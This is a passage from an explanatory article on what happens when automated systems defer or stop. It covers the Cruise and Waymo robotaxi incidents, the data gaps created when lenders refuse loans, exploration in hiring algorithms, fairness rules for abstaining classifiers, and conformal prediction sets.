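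Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the woman. Koopman is more critical of the car because it sped up while she was crossing its lane and did not react when the Nissan struck her a few feet away. They agree about what happened next, and Exponent says an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Koopman argues that the car should have waited briefly for a remote worker. A version of Chow's rule supports this. Suppose pulling over with someone underneath does 10,000 times as much harm as blocking a lane for two minutes while a worker checks the cameras. The car should then stay put unless the chance that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. A car that has just hit something it cannot identify has no basis for an estimate that low.

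Cruise designed the manoeuvre to get cars out of traffic after an incident. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced this choice. In the months before August 2023, San Francisco officials had documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The rule spared other drivers a delay but put anyone under the car at risk.

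The woman's legs caused the wheel fault, which then limited the harm. Without the fault, the car could have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

The human fallback also failed. One remote worker later recalled seeing the woman flung onto the hood and hearing the bumps, but the remote team classified the crash as a "minor collision". A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

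### What happened to Cruise

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", an extremely rare event. He and the chief operating officer kept the cars on the road because of the cars' overall safety record. By Cruise's count, this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But a single injury in five million miles is compatible with a true rate between about one per 200 million miles and one per 900,000. The record contained even less evidence about how the cars behaved after hitting someone.

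Cruise's greatest immediate trouble came from how it described the crash. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the company kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after the impact. Its staff did not mention the dragging when they briefed state and federal regulators. They tried to play a video that showed it, but had connection problems.

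On 24 October, California suspended Cruise's permit to run cars without drivers. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The company said the new version would have kept the car still on 2 October, according to the *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed an investigation by the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff (Axios, *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). Cruise later admitted to giving NHTSA a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). In December 2024, GM (2024) announced it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and resources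 the business would need.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars caused trouble by waiting for a person, two years after Cruise's car moved without doing so. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco, according to the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). Traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that they should go. Waymo introduced these requests "out of an abundance of caution" when it had fewer cars, and they worked in smaller outages. During the San Francisco power outage, a spike in requests led to a backlog. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street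 with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the December power outage in San Francisco. At a later hearing, city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more, as Wang reports in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Most crossings therefore did not involve a long wait, but a video at the hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars.

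The stalled cars and the emergency crews they blocked needed Waymo's help at the same time, and staff who tried to get the cars moved had to wait in a separate queue. The city's emergency director said staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, according to The Voice of San Francisco. That outlet and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

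Waymo paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving all its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and update its training for first responders.

### When every car asks at once

Triggers are *correlated* when one event sets off many of them. To see why this matters, suppose a company has ten remote workers who can each clear 30 requests an hour, or 300 in all, and its cars normally send 200 an hour. If the requests are independent, the hourly total will nearly always be between about 170 and 230 and practically never exceed 300, so ten workers should be enough.

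Then a power cut raises demand to 900 requests an hour. The workers still clear 300, so the queue grows by 600 an hour. A car that joins the queue after one hour would wait two hours. If the power comes back after two hours and demand returns to 200, the backlog of 1,200 would shrink by only 100 an hour and take 12 hours to clear, unless the cars withdraw their requests once the lights work again. In practice the queue would grow more slowly as more cars waited, because a waiting car sends no new requests, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

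The company's average would barely show the danger, because one hour of 900 requests in every thousand hours raises it only from 200 to 200.7 requests an hour. Human reviewers of loans or scans can also fall behind, but cars waiting for help can block the street.

Stalled cars can also block one another, as some robotaxis did in San Francisco, according to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law. Staff may therefore need to free particular cars first, which is hard if the system handles each car's request separately.

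The hypothetical company would need 30 workers to keep up with requests during the power cut, and most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Waymo's remedy is closer to changing when cars ask for help. If better information let the cars resolve three-quarters of the 900 requests themselves, ten workers could handle the remaining 225. Drivers and fire crews would wait less, but if a car misjudged a crossing, the people in the intersection would bear the consequences.

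When remote workers are overloaded, Koopman's remedy for the Cruise crash, which is for the car to wait for one after a collision, also becomes weaker. Waiting is safer only if a worker answers quickly. In a citywide power outage, a car with someone underneath it could end up in the same queue as hundreds of cars stopped at dark traffic lights, unless the company gives collisions priority.

### Crash records and incidents in 2026

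In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found problems including cars disrupting emergency crews and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

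A count of injury crashes leaves out most of the harm that fallbacks cause. The Cruise collision would count as one injury crash whether or not the car had dragged the woman. A stalled car that delays an ambulance is not counted because it has not crashed, even though the delay may harm the patient. The benefit of fewer crashes may well outweigh these delays, but crash figures alone are not enough to determine whether it does.

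In several incidents in 2026, self-driving cars stopped when they should have moved. A woman called the police after spending 50 minutes at an intersection behind two Waymo cars that did not move when the light turned green, according to Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*. In July, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders and demanded a solution from manufacturers, as Moon reports in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* (2026).

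In November the problem was cars that kept going when they should have stopped. California banned Waymo from its freeways after a string of incidents, including one in which a car tried to drive past a rolling police roadblock. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the company then issued a recall, carried out through a software update, over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and intersections where a person directs traffic. Police had also directed traffic by hand at some intersections during the San Francisco power cut. A car that crosses dark intersections more decisively will hold up fewer people, but it also has to notice any officer directing traffic there.

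## Credit refusals and the data that is never collected

A lender that wrongly refuses a loan gets no evidence of its mistake, because someone who never received the money can neither repay it nor default. When a robotaxi stalls by mistake, engineers can use the evidence to improve the next version. Australians who received false debts from income averaging could at least look for old payslips, but no document proves that a refused applicant would have repaid. The lender's fallback for applicants it is unsure about therefore also affects whether its data on people like them will ever improve.

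### Two rounds of lending

Suppose the lender has records of 10 newcomers to the country, 9 of whom repaid. The rule of succession puts the next newcomer's chance of repaying at (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 83%. The lender requires 90%, so every newcomer goes to the fallback. In fact, 95% of newcomers would repay. In each of two rounds, 100 newcomers apply.

If the fallback is automatic refusal, the lender learns nothing and refuses everyone again in the second round. Suppose instead that loan officers review the cases and approve 60 applicants, of whom 57 repay. The lender now has records of 70 newcomers, 66 of whom repaid, and its estimate rises to 93%. In the second round, the model approves all the newcomers itself.

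| | Automatic refusal | Review by loan officers |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: newcomers approved | 0 | 60 |
| Round 1: refused, but would have repaid | 95 | 38 |
| Estimated chance of repayment after round 1 | 83% | 93% |
| Round 2: newcomers approved | 0 | 100 |
| Round 2: refused, but would have repaid | 95 | 0 |

The loan officers in this example have no skill, since the people they approve repay no more often than the people they refuse. Their review closes the data gap simply because they approve some applicants. This matters because, as Sargeant and colleagues note in their legal analysis, a person who takes over an uncertain credit case cannot predict the outcome any better than the model can. If the officers were skilled, the people they approved would repay more often than the people they refused, so the model would become too optimistic about newcomers in general.

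The lender would also learn from lending if its pessimism was right. If only 80% of newcomers repaid, 12 of the 60 would default, its estimate of their repayment rate would fall to 81%, and it would have good reason to keep refusing them.

A lender will learn from its losses if it is too generous, but it may never learn that it is too strict. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that a lender that approves only people above its current threshold can end up with a threshold that is too high, and so approve too few people from minority groups.

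### Guessing the missing outcomes

*Selective labels* are outcomes that appear only after a positive decision. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that simple ways of handling them do not guarantee fair decisions.

Lenders often use *reject inference*, which *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, 2019) describes as assigning outcomes to refused applicants so that a model can learn from them too. The model's estimates then depend on the outcomes assigned. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) reports that a common approach in hiring software is to assume that nobody the firm declined to interview was worth hiring. If the lender likewise counted its 100 refused newcomers as defaulters, its estimate would drop from 83% to 9%, and its refusals would count as evidence against the next applicants.

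Other lenders' records are a better source. According to *Credit acceptance process strategy case studies* (2014), a credit bureau that records every loan in the market can fill in much of what a single bank misses. But these records don't help with people every lender has refused.

### People without a credit score

In the United States, credit bureaus keep a file on each person's borrowing, and statistical models turn the file into a score. A file with few accounts or a short history is called *thin*, and some files are too thin to score.

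In the latest count from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, Kambara and Luce (2025) estimate that 7.0 million adults had no credit record in December 2020, and about 25 million more had a record but no score. Together, the two groups made up one adult in eight. The report, *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, also corrects a widely cited estimate for 2010.

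| Share of US adults | 2010, original | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit record | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| Record with too little history for a score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
| Record with no recent activity, so no score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Credit score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The original data left out people whose files held only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Including them cut the number of people with no record in 2010 from 25.9 million to 13.5 million. But most of the people added still had no score, so the share of adults without one fell only from 19.3% to 18.4%. The correction therefore makes little difference to someone applying to a lender that requires a score. Kambara and Luce leave breakdowns by race, income and age to future analyses.

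Lenders tend to reject applicants who have no credit score, according to NASCUS's *CFPB Corrects Invisible Count as Millions Struggle to Shake Credit Limbo* (2025). Mortgage applicants may have another route through the software of Fannie Mae, a government-controlled company that buys mortgages from lenders. When nobody on an application has a credit score, the software assesses their cash flow instead, and a human underwriter makes the final decision (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, 2024). Fannie Mae has since added rent payments to the factors it considers.

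Rent and cash flow are examples of *alternative data*, which can show that someone pays reliably before anyone has lent them money. The Federal Reserve's *Consumer & Community Context* (2025) lists people with no credit score, or a low or middling one, among those most likely to benefit from alternative data. Such data would do less for someone who lives with family and pays no rent.

### How much thin files affect accuracy

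Scarce data can also hurt people who have a credit score, because the score may poorly predict the risk of lending to them. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied this using the credit records of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017. They grouped people demographically, inferring race and ethnicity from names and addresses and defining low-income applicants as the quarter with the lowest estimated incomes.

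To estimate whether refused mortgage applicants would have kept up with their payments, the researchers checked whether they fell at least 90 days behind on another debt within two years. Most had one, such as a credit card or car loan. The researchers then used AUC to measure how well VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, ranked people who kept up with payments above those who did not. AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for low-income applicants than for higher-income ones.

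Blattner and Nelson built their own models, including machine-learning ones with 219 variables, to test whether the gap came from lenders' scoring models, which are not allowed to use race to predict default and are trained on data in which minority applicants are outnumbered. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight narrowed the gap much. Reweighting helped the X-ray models that relied on chest tubes, but it cannot add information that is missing from a credit file.

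Differences in the thickness of files, past defaults and whether someone had a mortgage explained much more of the accuracy gap, 46% for minority applicants and 53% for low-income ones. This is a rough calculation, and it does not separate the effect of thin files from that of past defaults. AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Scores were also less accurate for people who had seriously defaulted before.

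Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. One possible reason is that disadvantaged borrowers have less stable incomes, which makes a first default harder to predict. If so, part of the uncertainty is aleatoric, and longer credit files would not remove it.

### What better data would change

Blattner and Nelson also modelled a lender that knows how noisy its information is. If the lender has only one source, such as a credit score, it estimates an applicant's creditworthiness as

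*w × what the score suggests + (1 − w) × the average for the applicant's group*

The weight *w* is between 0 and 1, and is lower when the score is noisier. Suppose the group average is 50, the lender requires 60 and an applicant's score suggests 70. If *w* is 0.8, the estimate is 66 and the lender approves the loan. If *w* is 0.4, the estimate is 58 and the lender refuses it. A lender without any prejudice can therefore refuse a good applicant just because the score is noisy.

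To fit the model to real data, the researchers needed to know how people on the edge of refusal repay. US regulators periodically examine whether banks lend enough in lower-income areas, and banks lend more there just before an examination. The researchers used these extra loans because they create repayment records for people whom the banks would otherwise have refused.

By this estimate, the noise in minority applicants' scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times that of the noise in other applicants' scores. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. Making scores equally precise for both groups would raise the minority approval rate by 8 percentage points, closing about half the gap.

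For low-income applicants, the gain would be only 0.8 points, partly because better information would also help lenders identify risky applicants they now approve. This estimate is less certain because the examinations had a statistically weaker effect on lending to low-income people.

Blattner and Nelson warn of *credit score hysteresis*, in which people with poor data get less credit and so continue to have poor data. Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025) found in *Credit Access in the United States* that by age 25, Black adults and people from low-income families already have lower credit scores than others, and that the differences persist throughout adulthood. This pattern fits hysteresis, but lasting differences in income could also produce it.

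### How much lender discretion adds

Bhutta and colleagues used nearly 9 million US mortgage applications from 2018 and 2019 to examine what happens when people make the final decision. Software had recommended for or against approving each application, using a statistical model of default that is not allowed to consider race. The lender's underwriter could overrule the recommendation either way.

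Lenders refused 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white ones. If they had followed the software's recommendations, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points, so underwriters' discretion did not noticeably widen it overall. But underwriters often decided differently from the software on individual applicants, so the researchers also compared people who had received the same recommendation.

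| Applicants compared | Black–white gap in refusals | Hispanic–white gap in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 points | 3.1 points |
| Same software recommendation | 4.3 points | 2 points |
| Also similar credit score, debts, income, loan and lender | 2 points | 1 point |

Much of the difference between the second and third rows seems to come from *overlays*, lenders' own limits on things like debt that are stricter than the software's. A lender can apply overlays equally to everyone and still exclude more Black applicants.

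Bhutta and colleagues think discrimination explains at most part of the remaining 2 percentage points. Among applicants who looked alike in the data, the software was 1.5 points less likely to recommend approving Black applicants than white ones. The software did not consider race, so these applicants must have differed in ways the data did not show, such as their cash reserves. The least strict lenders also had almost no unexplained gap.

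A well-known study of lending in the early 1990s estimated the unexplained gap at about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the improvement since then to better compliance with fair lending laws.

The study has two gaps that matter for people with thin files. It excludes applications without a credit score, where underwriters probably have to rely most on their own judgment. It also takes credit scores as given, so if a lender refuses a Black applicant because of a noisy score, the refusal counts as explained.

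### Giving uncertain applicants a bonus

A lender or employer can also favour applicants whose outcomes are uncertain, rather than refuse them, because it will learn the most from them. Li and colleagues tested this idea with machine learning on 88,666 job applications to a large American company. The company interviewed about 5% of applicants and hired about 10% of those it interviewed.

Their algorithm gives each applicant the score

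*predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × exploration bonus*

The *exploration bonus* measures how unusual an applicant is compared with the people in the training data. For a single yes-or-no feature, such as having a rare degree, the bonus for those who have it works out as

*√(share of past interviewees without the feature ÷ number with it)*

If 10 of 1,000 past interviewees had the degree, having it adds 1.96 × √(0.99 ÷ 10), or 0.62, to an applicant's score. An applicant without the degree gets 0.006. Once the company has interviewed 90 more people with the degree, the amount added for having it falls to 0.19. After that, the chances of an applicant with the degree depend more on how well those people did. The real algorithm combines many features, including education, work history, race and gender.

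Li and colleagues trained the algorithm on applications from 2016 and 2017 and had it choose among those from 2018 and early 2019. About 13% of applicants were Black or Hispanic.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share who are Black or Hispanic | Share hired after interview |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary machine learning | 4.2% | 32% (estimate) |
| Machine learning with the bonus | 24.3% | 27% (estimate) |

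Both algorithms greatly outperformed the recruiters, but they had opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. The number of interviews was fixed, so other applicants lost places. With the bonus, the Asian share of interviews fell from 57% to 43%, while the white share hardly changed.

A version with no data on race, ethnicity or gender chose Black or Hispanic applicants for 14% of interviews. The researchers also tried ordinary machine learning with a quota matching the applicant pool. Only about 10% of the people it chose would have been hired, perhaps because it had to fill places from each group at fixed intervals, regardless of how strong the candidates were at the time.

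Li and colleagues had to estimate the hiring rates for the algorithms because, like lenders, they had no outcomes for the people who were turned away. They inferred how those applicants would have done in interviews from similar people whom the company did interview. This would be misleading if recruiters had spotted hidden strengths in the people they chose, but the evidence suggests that they had not. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and applicants chosen by strict recruiters were no more likely to be hired than those chosen by lenient ones.

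Being hired is also an imperfect measure of quality, because it depends on the company's preferences and on whether the person accepts the offer. The researchers had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired.

The study is also weak evidence that learning itself helps. Neither algorithm visibly learned during the 16-month test, so the results mainly show what happens when a company interviews more unusual applicants. Learning appeared only in simulations. When the researchers made Black applicants' chances of being hired rise steadily, the algorithm with the bonus detected the change sooner than the ordinary one. When they made a minority group's chances fall, it sharply cut the number it selected from that group, which a quota would not have allowed.

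### The risks of lending to learn

An unsuccessful interview wastes a few hours, but a bad loan can cost the lender thousands of dollars and leave the borrower in debt. According to *Profitable Bandits* (2018), lenders cannot avoid choosing between using some clients to improve their risk estimates and treating everyone according to current estimates.

For the lender, the loss may be worth it if enough similar people will apply later. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default costs $900, so the lender breaks even when 90% of borrowers repay. In the two-round example, lending to 60 newcomers earns $3,000 if 95% of them repay and loses $6,000 if only 80% do. If the rate is 95%, each later round of 100 newcomers earns another $5,000. With one later round, lending to the first 60 pays off on average if the lender thinks there is at least about a 43% chance that the rate is 95% rather than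 80%. With ten later rounds, that chance only has to be about 10%.

A lender can also limit the cost by experimenting on only a small share of cases. *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, found that making 8% of decisions at random lowered the expected value of each decision by about half a percent. Collecting debts differs from granting loans, however, and the simulation did not measure the full effect on cash. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Blattner has proposed that banks lend to some people with low scores to see who repays, and says some financial technology companies already do so.

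None of this protects the borrowers who default. In the bad case, 12 newcomers end up with a default on file so that the lender can make better decisions about others. The default makes it harder for them to borrow again, and Blattner and Nelson's results suggest it also makes their scores less accurate.

Smaller loans would reduce the harm to both sides. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* suggests starting with a micro-loan or a card with a low limit. But small loans are a less reliable test, since someone who repays $200 on time may still default on $20,000.

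## Fairness rules for who is passed on, and their conflicts

A lender can slowly close a gap in its data by making loans and learning from the results. An operator can act sooner by adding a fairness rule to the trigger for passing cases on, such as requiring the model to decide the same share of every group's cases. Abstention alone does not seem to make a system fairer. Rosenblatt and Witter compared models with and without the option to abstain, and those without it did best on five of six fairness measures.

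Researchers have proposed at least five rules, mostly with demographic groups in mind.

| Rule | What it requires | When the operator needs group labels | What can stay unequal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | The model decides the same share of each group's cases | For every new case | Accuracy |
| Equal selective accuracy | The model is equally accurate on the cases it keeps from each group | For every new case | Coverage |
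| Error that never rises | No group's error on kept cases goes up as coverage falls | In training | Coverage, and how fast errors fall |
| Confidence with the same meaning | A score of 80% means 80% accuracy in each group | In training | Coverage and average accuracy |
| No harm | Each group's error on kept cases is no higher than it was without abstention | In training | Coverage and accuracy |

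None of these five rules limits the fallback's errors, so an operator can satisfy any of them and still leave a group with more wrong decisions than before. The fairness penalty in learning to defer, by contrast, covers final decisions no matter who makes them.

### Equal coverage or equal accuracy

The simplest way to equalise coverage is to give each group its own threshold. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) offers a more elaborate method that works on top of any model that outputs scores. The operator chooses a coverage level for each group, and the method looks for the most accurate classifier that meets those levels and approves the same share of each group's decided cases.

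The method needs people's features and groups to set its thresholds, but not their outcomes. This is useful for small groups, because a lender may have many applications from newcomers but few repayment records. Equal selective accuracy also requires outcomes, since the lender has to know how often the model is right in each group.

Equal coverage and equal selective accuracy can require opposite changes. In the invented lending example, the model keeps 95% of group A's cases and errs on 3% of those. It keeps 70% of group B's cases and errs on 10% of those. Equal coverage would move 25 of every 100 B cases from the reviewers back to the model. The model is wrong on 26.7% of the B cases it now passes on, and the table uses the same assumed error rate for the cases that move. Equal selective accuracy would instead send more of B's cases to reviewers. In the table, B's error rate on kept cases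 is assumed to fall to 3% if the model keeps only the 40% it is most confident about.

| Rule for group B | Coverage | Model error on kept cases | Total error if reviewers err on 5% | If they err on 20% | If they err on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selective accuracy | 40% | 3% | 4.2% | 13.2% | 25.2% |
| Original trigger | 70% | 10% | 8.5% | 13% | 19% |
| Equal coverage | 95% | 14.4% | 13.9% | 14.7% | 15.7% |

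Equal coverage is the best choice for B when the reviewers are the least accurate of the three sets, but the worst choice with either of the other two. It reduces B's errors only if reviewers would get more than 26.7% of the moved cases wrong. The lender would probably move the cases with the highest confidence first. If the model is wrong on only 20% of those, moving them reduces B's errors whenever reviewers would get more than 20% of them wrong.

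If reviewers err on 20% of cases, equal coverage causes about 1.7 more wrong decisions per 100 members of B but spares 25 people the wait for a review. Some applicants might prefer this trade-off.

Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that an operator could deliberately send more of a disadvantaged group's cases to human reviewers. They assume the reviewers are accurate and fair, and warn operators not to overlook this assumption. If the reviewers err on 40% of cases, this would do group B considerable harm.

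### Confidence that means the same in each group

Bu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, try to fix the confidence score itself. They prove that if a yes-or-no model's scores are calibrated within every group, a stricter threshold raises accuracy on kept cases for all groups. This is because each group's accuracy on kept cases then equals the average confidence on those cases, and removing the least confident ones raises that average. Calibration also rules out groups for whom the model is wrong more than half the time, as it was for blond men in CelebA, because the model's preferred answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

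A training penalty pushes the model towards this condition. The model learns one set of features for everyone, and each group gets its own small predictor on top. If a person's group still helps to predict the outcome, that group's predictor will do better than one from a randomly chosen group. The penalty grows with this advantage, so training favours features that make the predictors agree. The finished model does not need anyone's group as an input. But each predictor learns from its own group's outcomes, so the penalty is likely to be unreliable for a group with few records.

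Coverage can be as unequal as possible even when scores are perfectly calibrated. In the earlier example of 1,000 people, once the scores were corrected, a 75% threshold sent everyone in the small group to the fallback and no one in the large group.

Shah and colleagues turn the effect that Bu and colleagues prove into a fairness rule for models that predict numbers. If *t* is a stricter limit on uncertainty than *u*, then for every group

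*mean squared error at t ≤ mean squared error at u*

They prove that a model satisfies this if its features give the same average outcome and variance in every group. One of their two training methods uses a penalty like that of Bu and colleagues, and the other directly penalises group differences in the predicted average and variance. Both methods need group labels only during training.

This rule allows large gaps between groups, because one group's error can fall slowly while another's falls fast. For example, the model for the MultiNLI sentence pairs would at first have met an equivalent rule while the gap between its two worst-off groups grew.

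### Abstaining without harm

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, add a guarantee for each group's accuracy. Their method has two stages. First, an optimisation program goes through the training cases and decides whether to keep, reverse or pass on each of the model's answers. It minimises errors on kept cases while meeting three conditions:

- The gap between groups, for example in approval rates, stays below a chosen limit.
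- The share of cases passed on stays below a cap in each group.
- Each group's error rate on kept cases is no higher than the original model's, apart from any slack the operator allows.

The program needs the right answers, which nobody has for new cases, so in the second stage the researchers train two neural networks to imitate the program's decisions.

The guarantee holds exactly only for the program. In tests on three standard datasets, the network that decides when to abstain matched 80% to 96% of the program's choices on the training data. Compared with two earlier methods, the method usually reduced gaps between groups more and lost less accuracy, but a group's accuracy sometimes fell slightly below its original level.

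The "no harm" test also covers only the cases the model keeps. In the lending example, the trigger passes because it lowers the model's error on B's kept cases from 15% to 10%. But if the fallback is automatic refusal, B's total error rises from 15% to 25%.

A group's accuracy can hold steady while many of its members are made worse off. Yin and colleagues describe a model that approves 30% of one group and 70% of another, when the largest allowed gap is 10 points and the model may pass on at most 10% of each group. Passing on 10% of the second group, all of whom the model would have approved, still leaves a gap of 30 points. The method can then refuse another 20% of that group whom the model would have approved, leaving 40% approved. This brings the gap within the limit, but nobody in the first group benefits. The example leaves out the accuracy condition, which would block some of these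 reversals.

*Levelling down* means making one group worse off without helping another. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) found severe levelling down in a method that equalises error rates without abstaining. The method lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-off group.

A group's approval rate also depends on whether the operator counts the people who are passed on. Suppose a model approves 30% of a group and then passes on 10% of the group, all people it would have refused. Its approval rate among decided cases rises to 33%, although it has approved nobody new. Yin and colleagues avoid this by dividing approvals by everyone in the group, while Schreuder and Chzhen divide by decided cases only. An operator using the second measure could make a group's approval rate look better just by delaying refusals.

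Suspected unfairness can also trigger deferral. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, present an interpretable system that can reject predictions that seem unfair as well as uncertain ones. The benefit still depends on the reviewer being fairer than the model.

### Many overlapping groups

People belong to several groups at once. A lender with separate thresholds for women, young people and newcomers would not know which one to use for a young woman who recently moved to the country. If the lender set a threshold for every combination of groups, it would soon run out of data. Ten yes-or-no attributes, each of which can be yes, no or ignored, define 59,048 possible groups besides the whole population.

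Casacuberta and Kanade (2025), in *Selective omniprediction and fair abstention*, use a single predictor for all of them. It must be calibrated and *multiaccurate*, which means that its average prediction matches the average outcome in every group on a list the operator draws up in advance. The groups may overlap. They show how to turn this predictor into a system that abstains optimally within each listed group as well as overall.

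"Optimally" here means the same as in Chow's rule, where every abstention carries the same fixed penalty. The system can still abstain on 5% of one group and 30% of another if the second is harder to predict. The operator has to know which groups to list and have enough data to check the predictor's averages in each.

### How conformal prediction sets work

A person can choose an answer from the list in a conformal prediction set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, describe the usual way to build lists that contain the true answer 90% of the time:

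1. Collect cases with known answers that the model did not train on, called *calibration cases*.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true answer. If the model gave the true answer 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With 99 calibration cases, it is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, list every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, this means every answer with a probability of at least 15%.

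The method works because a new case from the same population, when ranked with the other 99, is equally likely to place anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

Researchers use "coverage" to mean both the share of lists that contain the true answer and the share of cases that a model decides itself. *True-answer coverage* is a clearer name for the first. A system could have 90% true-answer coverage and decide no cases itself, if every list had two or more answers and a person always chose between them.

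Some applied papers describe the 90% coverage rate as a personalised measure of uncertainty. Hullman and colleagues say this is a mistake, because the rate is only an average. A hospital could average 90% with true-answer coverage of 72% for a group that makes up a tenth of its patients and 92% for everyone else.

One remedy is to calculate a separate cut-off for each group, but this requires enough calibration cases from every group. With eight or fewer cases from a group, even the highest score is too low a cut-off to guarantee 90% coverage, so the method has to list every possible answer. If the system passes on any case with more than one answer listed, it will pass on the entire group.

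### Prediction sets in human decisions

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which people were more accurate on average with conformal prediction sets than with sets that always had three answers.

A second trial tested whether the lists help with all groups equally. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited 600 people online and assigned 200 to each of three tasks:

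- Name the occupation of a person in a photograph shown for one second, from 20 options. The groups were the age groups of the people pictured.
- Name the occupation of the subject of a short biography, from 10 options. The groups were men and women.
- Name the emotion in an actor's voice, from eight options. The groups were again men and women.

For each task, 50 people worked without help and 50 saw each of three kinds of list. The first kind contained the true answer 90% of the time overall, and the second did so 90% of the time within each group. The third kind was not conformal, and its target average length was set so that about 90% of lists contained the true answer. Everyone answered 20 practice questions and then 50 more.

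The researchers measured how much the lists helped by comparing the odds of a correct answer for people who had a list with the odds for people who had none. In the table, "unevenness" is this figure for the group the lists helped most divided by the figure for the group they helped least, so 1 means equal help. The other two columns show the largest differences between groups.

| Task | Kind of list | Gap in true-answer coverage | Gap in average list length | Unevenness of help |
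|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90% overall | 11.4 points | 0.75 answers | 1.26 |
| Photographs | 90% in each group | 2.6 points | 3.16 answers | 1.51 |
| Photographs | Chosen average length | 5.8 points | 1.10 answers | 1.11 |
| Biographies | 90% overall | 2.7 points | 0.03 answers | 1.12 |
| Biographies | 90% in each group | 0.0 points | 0.43 answers | 1.33 |
| Biographies | Chosen average length | 3.3 points | 0.01 answers | 1.34 |
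| Voices | 90% overall | 3.9 points | 0.07 answers | 1.01 |
| Voices | 90% in each group | 0.6 points | 0.71 answers | 1.28 |
| Voices | Chosen average length | 2.8 points | 0.12 answers | 1.02 |

In all three tasks, equalising true-answer coverage across groups made the lists' benefit less equal. Cresswell and colleagues explain that the model needs longer lists to reach 90% coverage for a difficult group, and long lists are less useful. In the photograph task, the equal-coverage lists raised the odds of a correct answer by 37% for the youngest group and lowered them by 9% for the oldest, though the drop was not statistically significant.

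The researchers recommend aiming for lists of similar length instead. This seems to help, but it doesn't guarantee a fair result. The trial supports the recommendation when comparing the two kinds of conformal list, but less clearly for the third kind. In the biography task, the third kind of list was almost equally long for men and women, yet its help was the most uneven. In the photograph task, it differed more in length between groups than the 90%-overall lists did, but it helped more evenly.

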